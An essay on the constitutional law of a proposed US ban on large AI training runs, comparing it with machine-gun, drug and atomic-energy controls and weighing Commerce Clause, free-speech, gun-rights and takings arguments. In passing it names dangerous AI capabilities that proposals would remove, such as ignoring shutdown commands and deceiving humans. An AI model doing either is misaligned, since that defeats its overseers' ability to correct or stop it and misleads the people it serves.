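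Chips also last longer than both kinds of ingredient. A chemist who turns cold medicine into methamphetamine uses it up, and a reactor gradually uses up its fuel, but a chip can run for years. Its owner can use it to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, then switch it to a forbidden training run overnight. Registering each buyer, as pharmacies do with cold medicine, would show officials who has the chips but not how they are used. MIRI's draft would therefore have inspectors verify how chips are used in monitored facilities.

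Other proposals, such as the U.S. Senate bill against new AI data centres, regulate the data centre itself. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress defined a covered data centre as machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At 40 per cent of capacity, a centre of that size would complete 10^25 operations in about three days. A centre a tenth as large would fall outside the definition but could do the same work in a month.

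Better training methods also weaken hardware controls, which was the main point of backslashN's post. If leading models need less computing than outsiders had assumed, plans that depend on monitoring the largest clusters of chips may miss smaller clusters that are big enough to train them. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than one such plan had assumed. Nesov was less worried because he expected the most capable models to need a great deal of computing even with the new methods, so it matters which capabilities are dangerous and how much computing they require.

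The trade in chips helps the government's constitutional argument in easy cases and could cause it a little trouble in hard ones. Congress can clearly regulate chips as they cross state lines. It could set up a system to regulate their sale and defend the training ban as a way to make that system work. A challenger would reply, as Judge Edith Jones did about home stills, that Congress could use a milder tool than a ban on local activity. The government would answer that sales rules don't affect chips already in a warehouse, which seems good enough under *Raich*.

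### Models that people already have

In 1986 Congress let people keep their machine guns and allowed no new ones. That limited the supply fairly well, because guns wear out, each has a serial number, and the government knows roughly how many there are. A similar exemption for existing AI models would do little to limit their supply, because anyone with a copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model can make another. Its 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a fast office connection of ten gigabits a second can send that in about eleven minutes.

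An exemption could still limit which models circulated, even if it couldn't limit the number of copies. But people could make an exempt model more capable by training it further, so Congress would have to decide how much more training turns a legal old model into an illegal new one. Gun law has no exact equivalent, though converting a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun comes close.

Copying also undermines the argument from *Rambo* that an illegal machine gun must have been illegally transferred. A person could legally own one copy of an AI model, make a second at home, and break a rule against new copies without dealing with anyone else. The government would do better to rely on the second *Stewart* ruling, about homemade guns.

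In 1946 Congress took the opposite approach with nuclear material, making all of it government property and compensating the owners. Sanders and Casar propose something closer to that for superintelligence. Their department would supervise its destruction and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, from other advanced systems. Officials can weigh plutonium and check it against a company's records, but when they watch a company delete a file, they cannot be sure that nobody copied it beforehand.

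Copies of a trained model are hard to recover, which makes a ban on possession less effective. It also makes a ban on production more reasonable, since stopping a training run is easier than finding the model afterwards. Federal drug law has worked imperfectly, and a court applying the rational basis test would not require an AI ban to work perfectly.

### Bans that would bind the government

All three older bans let the government produce what private citizens may not. The machine-gun ban exempts government bodies, and the government paid for the marijuana farm at the University of Mississippi. The Atomic Energy Act authorises the government to make atomic weapons (42 U.S.C. § 2121) and forbids everyone else to make them (§ 2122).

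Some of the AI proposals would allow no such exception. Sanders and Casar say in their summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and list no exemption for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If they intend the ban to cover the government, the bill should say so explicitly, because the Supreme Court normally presumes that the word "person" in a federal law does not include the government. It applied that presumption to a federal agency in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader, but a court might still want clearer wording before concluding that Congress had barred the Pentagon from building a weapon.

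Congress doesn't need the Commerce Clause to restrict federal agencies, because it creates and funds them and makes rules for the armed forces. State universities are a harder case, but *Reno v. Condon* supports covering them too. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress regulate states that held drivers' data because the law also covered private resellers and didn't order state officials to regulate anyone. A ban on large training runs that applied equally to Stanford and the University of California would fit that rule.

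A ban that also binds the government would look less like the 1946 Act, which kept the material for bombs in the government's own hands, so government lawyers would have to describe the ban as protection against a danger instead of as a way to arm the country. But the ban would have fewer gaps, because an exemption for defence work would let contractors train very capable models, which somebody could steal.

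Enforcement might be the larger practical problem, because the Justice Department would have to investigate and perhaps prosecute people who also work for the president. A treaty like MIRI's would probably need to bind governments anyway, since other countries are unlikely to stop their own training runs while the American military continues. Foreign inspectors would then monitor American government projects, which the machine-gun and drug laws never required.

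### How much judges defer to a forecast

Heroin and machine guns had already harmed people when Congress banned them, and atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before Congress controlled plutonium. The harm that most worries supporters of a training ban hasn't happened. Roll Call reported that Sanders compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The summary of the data-centre bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), collects warnings from AI researchers, including a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These are serious people, but their warnings are forecasts, and other experts disagree.

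Courts usually let Congress act on forecasts. In *Marshall v. United States* (1974), about treatment for drug addicts, the Supreme Court said that Congress's options must be "especially broad" where there is medical and scientific uncertainty. *Raich* also rested on a prediction about leakage that nobody had to prove. In national security cases, the justices have been, if anything, more willing to accept an official assessment of a danger before any harm occurs.

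Judges decide for themselves whether an activity is economic, as they did in *Morrison*, rather than deferring to Congress. A finding that superintelligence might kill millions of people would therefore not establish that training is economic activity. Under the Commerce Clause, a finding that exempt training runs would supply models to the national market would be more useful. Congress should make both findings, because the danger would matter more to a court that relied on the war powers.

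Judges also examine Congress's findings more closely when a law restricts a constitutional right. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), an abortion case, the Court said it had a duty to review such findings independently. It rejected some of them but upheld the law. If training a model counted as protected speech, courts would apply a stricter test to the forecast.

### A company that never sells its model

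Suppose Congress has banned training runs above 10^25 operations and has also set up charters, inspections and rules for selling AI. A chemical company in Houston buys 10,000 chips from a seller in Arizona, installs them in its own building and trains a model on them for 87 days. At the speed assumed earlier, the run takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the limit. Only the company's chemists use the model, and it never leaves the building. The company admits all this but argues that Congress had no power to ban the run.

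A company that trains a large model only for its own use would probably lose under *Raich*. It has made something that other firms sell nationwide, and it now needs to buy less access to their models. It might later sell the model, or an employee might copy it onto a drive. A court would consider everyone who trains large models for their own use and ask only whether Congress could reasonably think that exempting them would weaken its control of the national market. The company's best reply would be that its model has a narrow use and that nobody has shown any leakage from models like it. O'Connor might have accepted that argument, because she wanted evidence about the particular group before the Court. Thomas would side with the company even without that evidence, because he would see no trade in what it did.

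If the same company had bought the chips and then sold access to the model, a challenge to the ban would be very weak under current law. If the ban came without charters or sales rules, the government would depend more on the court accepting that training for internal use is itself economic activity. I expect most judges would accept this for a chemical company but hesitate more over a university.

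The machine-gun cases help the government less, and they don't all favour the same side. The *Rambo* argument fails because the company made the model itself, without a prior illegal transfer. The argument that machine guns are things in interstate commerce applies to the chips but not the model. Kozinski's first *Stewart* opinion would favour the company, since he thought that parts having crossed a state line was not enough to link a new object to commerce. His second opinion favours the government, and so does Judge Flaum's view that people who make a banned product for themselves defeat Congress's attempt to limit the supply.

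A judge in Houston would have to follow the Fifth Circuit, which relied on decades of earlier gun laws in *Knutson*. AI has no such history of legislation, so the company could say that *Knutson* doesn't apply. Congress could strengthen the government's position by limiting the ban to training runs on chips that have moved in interstate commerce. The Arizona purchase would then satisfy that requirement, much as a gun that once crossed a state line satisfies the one in the federal ban on possession by felons. The full Fifth Circuit may decide in *Squire* whether such a link is enough. Even Alito's dissent in *Rybar* would help the company only a little, because he objected to a ban on possession and this company produced something.

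If Congress had copied the Atomic Energy Act, the company would be guilty as soon as it ran the chips without a licence, regardless of where the chips came from or whether anyone bought the model. The constitutional argument would be harder to predict, because no court has explained why Congress may apply the Act's rules to a private plant that sells nothing. The federal property power would not help, since the company owns the chips. The government would have to argue that a stolen or misused model could cause damage in other states, or that the ban protects the country from its enemies.

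That second argument has some force against this company, because a model that is good at chemistry might help somebody make a chemical weapon. A judge would probably defer to a finding by Congress that foreign governments were trying to steal such models. If the company had trained its model to predict when its pumps would break down, the defence argument would be much weaker, but the argument from *Raich* would be almost the same.

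## Would free speech, gun or property rights defeat a ban that federal power allows?

The chemical company in Houston would probably lose if it argued only that Congress lacked the power to ban its training run. It could separately argue that the ban violated one of its rights. Congress may regulate the interstate trade in newspapers, for instance, but it may not use that power to punish editors for criticising it. In challenges to the older bans, gun owners relied on the right to bear arms, Angel Raich claimed a right to treat her pain, and a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb relied on freedom of the press. An AI developer would mainly claim freedom of speech, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether training a model counts as speech.

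### Machine guns and the right to bear arms

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home, holding that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to have weapons for self-defence. Justice Antonin Scalia limited that right to weapons "in common use", a phrase from a 1939 case about short-barrelled shotguns, as Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026) explains. He tied the limit to an old tradition of forbidding people to carry "dangerous and unusual weapons". Handguns are dangerous but very common, so the right covers them. Scalia also thought it would be "startling" if federal restrictions on machine guns were unconstitutional. That remark did not decide the case, but lower courts usually follow detailed remarks by the Supreme Court.

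The Supreme Court changed how judges decide Second Amendment cases in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). Judges now ask whether the words of the amendment cover what the person did. If they do, the government must show that its law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Judges may no longer weigh a law's benefits for public safety against its burden on gun owners. Defendants charged under section 922(o), the machine-gun ban, argued that *Bruen* had undermined earlier rulings against defendants like them. A federal trial judge in Kansas agreed and dismissed the charges against Tamori Morgan, who had an automatic rifle and a device for converting a pistol to automatic fire.

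In *United States v. Morgan* (2025), the Tenth Circuit reversed that dismissal. It required Morgan to show that people commonly use machine guns for self-defence. He cited 740,000 registered machine guns, but the government answered that most of them belonged to public bodies and that private citizens could trade only about 235,000. The judges added that even an exact count of privately owned machine guns would not show how many people used them for self-defence, and Morgan had no evidence on that.

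A month earlier, the Sixth Circuit had upheld the machine gun ban in *United States v. Bridges*. Jaquan Bridges had fired a pistol converted to fire automatically at police from his car on a Memphis highway. Judge Griffin (2025) accepted that a machine gun is one of the "Arms" the Second Amendment mentions, so the government had to justify banning it, but he thought the tradition of banning dangerous and unusual weapons was justification enough. He also gave the simpler reason that his court had upheld the ban in 2009 by applying *Heller*, which the Supreme Court later endorsed in *Bruen*.

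The Eighth Circuit did not address the history. Isaac Charles, whose pistol had a 3D-printed conversion device, had brought a facial challenge, so he had to show that the ban was invalid in every case it covers. Judge Erickson (2025), in *United States v. Isaac Charles*, pointed out that the federal definition of a machine gun includes guns mounted on warships and helicopters, which nobody can carry, and that the right to "bear" arms covers only weapons a person can carry. Chief Judge Steven Colloton agreed that Charles should lose but would have relied on the court's 2008 precedent. He called the majority's approach "quite unfair" because the government had never made that argument and Charles had no chance to answer it.

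In Jamaion Wilson's case, the Fifth Circuit panel followed a 2016 ruling that had counted 175,977 machine guns in private hands and found that too few to be common. Two Supreme Court justices had once considered about 200,000 stun guns enough, but stun guns were legal in 45 states, while 34 states ban machine guns. Judge Don Willett wrote in January 2026 that guns held by the police did not count. In April, explaining why he would not rehear the case, he wrote that it was hard to call machine guns unusual when millions were on the federal register. His total was about ten times the number open to private trade, so he seems to have included guns he had excluded in January. Judge Andrew Oldham objected more directly, repeating in the Fifth Circuit's November order on the Temple Gun Club that he knew of "no historical justification for banning machine guns."

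The other rulings since *Bruen* have favoured the government. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in December 2025, in the case of a man who had transferred a machine gun to an undercover agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban in Split Decision*. The Third Circuit followed in September 2026. In *United States v. Berger*, Judge Bibas (2026) argued that machine guns are poor weapons for self-defence because they are hard to aim. He quoted an army manual that teaches soldiers to use automatic fire when precision matters less.

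Bibas's focus on what the weapon does avoids a problem with judging a weapon by how many people own it. Machine guns are rare in private hands partly because Congress cut off the supply in 1986. If rarity alone justified a ban, Congress could ban any new weapon by acting before many people had bought it. The Supreme Court may say more about this in the AR-15 rifle cases it heard on December 2. Bragg (2026), in *Supreme Court asks*, reported that several justices questioned whether a gun's popularity alone could protect it. A decision should come by summer 2027.

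An AI developer could not rely on the Second Amendment unless a court treated a model as a weapon that a person can carry. The First Amendment has no common-use test, so having many customers would not give a developer a right to train models.

### Raich's claim to pain relief

The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Raich* left open whether the ban on marijuana violated the patients' right to due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking anyone's liberty without "due process of law", and courts have long held that this protects a few basic liberties as well as fair procedures. Under *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), a case about assisted suicide, a judge must describe the claimed liberty precisely and then decide whether it is deeply rooted in the country's history.

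The Ninth Circuit rejected Raich's claim in March 2007. She had asserted a broad right to make medical decisions that would preserve her life and spare her intolerable pain. The judges narrowed it to a right to use marijuana for those purposes, on a doctor's advice, after everything else had failed. Americans had used marijuana legally for much of the country's history, but by 2007 only 11 states had legalised it again for medical use. The court concluded that the right was not yet fundamental, though it thought that might change. It left open whether Raich could plead necessity if she were charged.

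How a court describes a right therefore matters, but a developer would struggle under any description. A right to run a very large computation has no history, and the developer's need for it is much less pressing than Raich's need for pain relief. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect this kind of claim to fail. (Scher works at MIRI and Mark at another group concerned with AI risk, and both favour restrictions.) They think procedure could matter more, because if a law entitled developers to a licence once they met certain conditions, officials could not refuse one without a fair process.

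### Taking uranium and stopping a magazine

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Congress promised such payment when it took over the country's nuclear material in 1946. Under the current Act, if Congress declares a war or national emergency, regulators may take back nuclear material from licensed companies, but the government must pay for any damage this causes. Congress also revoked patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and promised to compensate the owners. These provisions make control more expensive but do not prevent it, and they do not require payment to a company that never gets a licence.

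The Act's restrictions on information led to a harder fight. The Act defines "restricted data" to include all data on the design of atomic weapons or the production of special nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act covers it as soon as anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The government can ask a judge to stop its publication.

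In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the federal government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren worried about restraining the press but thought that wrongly allowing publication could lead to thermonuclear war, so he ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts.

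Warren had to explain why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. He reasoned that the papers were mostly about past events, that the government had not shown how they would harm national security, and that no statute had authorised an order against the newspapers, whereas Congress had authorised such an order in *The Progressive*'s case.

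The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard arguments on September 13. Three days later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had collected much of the same information. Because the information was now public, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right. His ruling shows that a judge may stop a publication to prevent a catastrophe, but it binds no other court. Such an order also achieves little once other people can work out the same facts.

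### The argument that training is speech

Unlike Warren's order, which stopped publication of an article, a training ban would stop a computation. To invoke the First Amendment, a developer would have to connect that computation with speech, and could start by citing rulings on computer code.

In the 1990s, federal export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted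 to post encryption programs for his students, and the Sixth Circuit set a binding precedent that the First Amendment protects source code.

The Second Circuit went further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), accepting that even object code, the version a machine runs, can be speech. But it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did to a DVD rather than the information it conveyed to a reader. A developer could cite *Corley* to argue that code can be speech, but the government would respond that the court still allowed a restriction on what code does.

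Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They read the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein* as denying that object code is speech, though the panel left that question open. Their conclusion about weights is still reasonable. Programmers exchange ideas by writing and reading algorithms, but a computation produces the weights, and hardly anyone exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers. A developer could answer that some researchers study weights to learn how models work.

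The developer might do better to argue that training is a way of handling information than to rely on the weights. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors, and said that creating and spreading information are both speech. The same year, in a case about violent video games, the Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts "creating, distributing, or consuming speech". On this view, a training run creates a new source of information from a body of text, and a ban would prevent that.

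*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) adds an argument about editing. Florida and Texas had tried to limit how social media companies remove or rank users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company creates its own expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's speech. AI developers also choose which texts to train on, then train the model to answer in certain ways and refuse some requests.

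But most of those choices concern what kind of model to build, and a ban on large training runs would leave a developer free to make them in a smaller model. Kagan also said the Court was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company is expressing anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool. The Court sent both cases back because the companies had challenged every application of the laws without examining them all. A developer would have a better chance if it challenged a training ban as applied to a particular model.

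### Files that print guns

The dispute most like a challenge to an AI training ban is about computer files for making guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article on the website of a University of Richmond law journal, reports that the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law under the First and Second Amendments.

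The challengers lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect distributing "purely functional code" for printing guns, according to Capriel (2026), in *Challenge To 3D-Printed Gun Law Fails, 3rd Circ. Rules*. It accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the challengers had not given enough facts to show theirs was expressive, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported.

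In April the court refused to rehear the case, according to Knapp (2026) in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. The challengers, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), petitioned the Supreme Court in August, arguing that the Third Circuit's ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts. They want the justices to decide whether the First Amendment covers code whenever it communicates something, or only when there is further evidence that it is expressive.

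Under the Third Circuit's approach, a file of weights looks rather like a file for a gun, because each is a set of numbers that people get to run on a machine. An AI developer could probably offer better evidence of expression by describing how it chose the training data and why it taught the model to answer as it does. But New Jersey's law restricts giving files to other people, which is much closer to ordinary speech than a training run inside one building. If a state may forbid distributing the file, Congress should have less trouble forbidding the computation that produces one. A Supreme Court ruling for Defense Distributed would help AI developers more against laws on publishing weights than against a ban on training.

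### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

A developer could also argue that if a chatbot's answers are speech, a ban on training the chatbot is a little like a ban on building printing presses.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

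Judges more readily find speech protected when a person uses AI to say something. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election material after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model speech rights of its own.

Even if all output counted as speech, the developer would not automatically win. Newspapers publish speech, yet Congress can make them obey labour and antitrust laws. The court would still have to decide which First Amendment test applies to the ban and whether the ban passes it.

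### Testing a limit on size

Suppose Congress forbids training runs above 10^25 operations. The government would first argue that no First Amendment test applies, because the ban restricts a physical process. The right to publish instructions for distilling whiskey does not include a right to distil it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure also stopped the shop selling books, but the Court applied no First Amendment test because the law was aimed at conduct unrelated to books.

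The developer's best answer would be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large publishers paid. Although paper and ink are not speech, the Court struck the tax down because it singled out the press and, within the press, those few publishers. A developer would argue that it needs computing as a newspaper needs paper and ink, and that a threshold of 10^25 operations similarly singles out the largest producers.

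The comparison is good but incomplete. A large training run can produce a model that forecasts weather or controls a robot, so a ban on all large runs would not apply only to companies that produce text. That argument would be weaker if Congress banned only the training of language models. The developer would also have to explain why a law aimed at danger from large models resembles a tax with no such purpose.

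If a court did apply a test, it would next consider whether the ban depends on the content of speech. An inspector can count operations without reading the training data or the model's answers, so the ban is content-neutral. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws, which is stricter than the rational basis test, but laws often survive it. The classic version of intermediate scrutiny comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. This version has four conditions.

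1. Congress must have the power to pass the law. This brings back the arguments over the Commerce Clause and the war powers, because a ban that fails there fails here too.

2. The law must serve an important interest. Preventing attacks on computer networks or help with biological weapons would qualify, but the government would need more than speculation. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that would shut the video app down in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. They gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction and did not wait for the harm to happen.

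3. The interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression. The government had also defended the TikTok law as a way to stop China secretly manipulating what users saw. That reason was closer to a concern about speech, and the Court relied on the one about data. A careful Congress would write findings about hacking and weapons, and would leave out complaints that chatbots spread false or persuasive ideas.

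4. The law must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The government does not have to choose the mildest possible rule. But in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court struck down 35-foot buffer zones around Massachusetts abortion clinics because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures. A developer would say that Congress could have required safety tests or guarded data centres, and that many large runs are harmless.

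The government is most likely to lose on the fourth condition. A flat ban would give developers no way to continue, whereas TikTok could have stayed open under a new owner. A charter for developers who meet safety conditions would help if the law set clear conditions and officials decided quickly. Without a charter, the government would have to persuade the judges that nobody can yet tell a safe large training run from a dangerous one. Many supporters of a ban believe this, and the ban would probably survive if Congress made a well-supported finding that it is true.

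### Testing a limit on capability

Suppose Congress forbids training any model that can do certain dangerous things, whatever the size of the training run. This would fit the danger better than a ban based on size, because it would leave harmless large models alone. But whether it is content-neutral would depend on which capabilities Congress lists.

A ban on models that can break into computers or copy themselves to other machines concerns what a program does, so under the reasoning in *Corley* a court would probably treat it as content-neutral and apply the four conditions above. The ban would easily meet the second condition and would do better on the fourth than a limit on size would.

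To enforce a ban on models that can explain how to make nerve gas, however, an official would have to read the models' answers, which the Supreme Court has treated as a sign that a law is content-based. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must prove that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest. The second requirement would be hard to meet, because Congress could instead require developers to train models to refuse such questions, or punish people who seek help with a weapon.

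The government sometimes wins even under a demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let Congress forbid Americans to give foreign terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution. It deferred to the government's view that any help would free a group's resources for violence. But that law covered only help given to or coordinated with listed foreign groups, and people could still say what they liked on their own. A ban on AI training would cover a developer working for ordinary American customers.

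Capability bans also risk being vague. Due process requires a criminal law to make clear what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not tell how much risk was enough. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on features that "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar problem. Courts also demand more precision the more likely a law is to restrict speech, and one of the bill's examples, "deceiving humans", comes close to regulating the content of a model's output.

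A limit on size is therefore the safer way to write the ban for free speech purposes. It is cruder, but a judge is likely to review it more leniently, and a developer can know in advance whether it applies. Congress could add a capability rule for a short list of actions, such as breaking into computers, in a separate section so that a court could strike down one rule and keep the other. Congress should be careful with exemptions, because they can make a ban content-based. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), an exception for calls collecting government debts did this to a ban on robocalls, and the Court removed the exception. An exemption for models trained on "educational" material could also make the AI ban content-based.

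The ban would be at greatest legal risk if it extended to research, as MIRI's draft treaty would. A law that stopped scientists publishing work on more efficient training would clearly restrict speech. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, an order against speech before it happens. They expect courts to allow it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren found such a threat in a description of a hydrogen bomb, which already existed, but a paper on training a model with fewer operations would be several uncertain steps from a catastrophe.

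### Payment for idle chips and halted runs

A developer that lost on free speech might still seek compensation. If the ban took effect after day 60 of the Houston company's 87-day training run, the company would have used about $28.8 million worth of computing (10,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours × $2 per chip per hour) on a model it could not finish.

A company barred from training AI would probably get no compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to pay a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned beer. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is an even closer precedent. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close because it wanted their workers and equipment for more useful mining. The owners kept their mines but could not run them, and the Court refused them compensation.

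When a rule limits how owners use their property, courts now usually consider how much the owner loses, whether the owner reasonably expected to be free of the rule, and what kind of interference is involved. A company with idle chips can use them to run permitted models, or sell them. Anyone who bought chips after members of Congress had proposed a training ban would also find it harder to argue that they didn't expect one.

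The claim would be much stronger if officials took the chips or the weights for the government's own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay for raisins it takes from growers, just as it must pay for land. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay for destroying a dangerous model, as Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence. In 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for their value because they carried a disease that harmed apple trees, and government lawyers would describe the model as the same kind of hazard. If they lost, the developer would normally get money, and the ban would stay in force.
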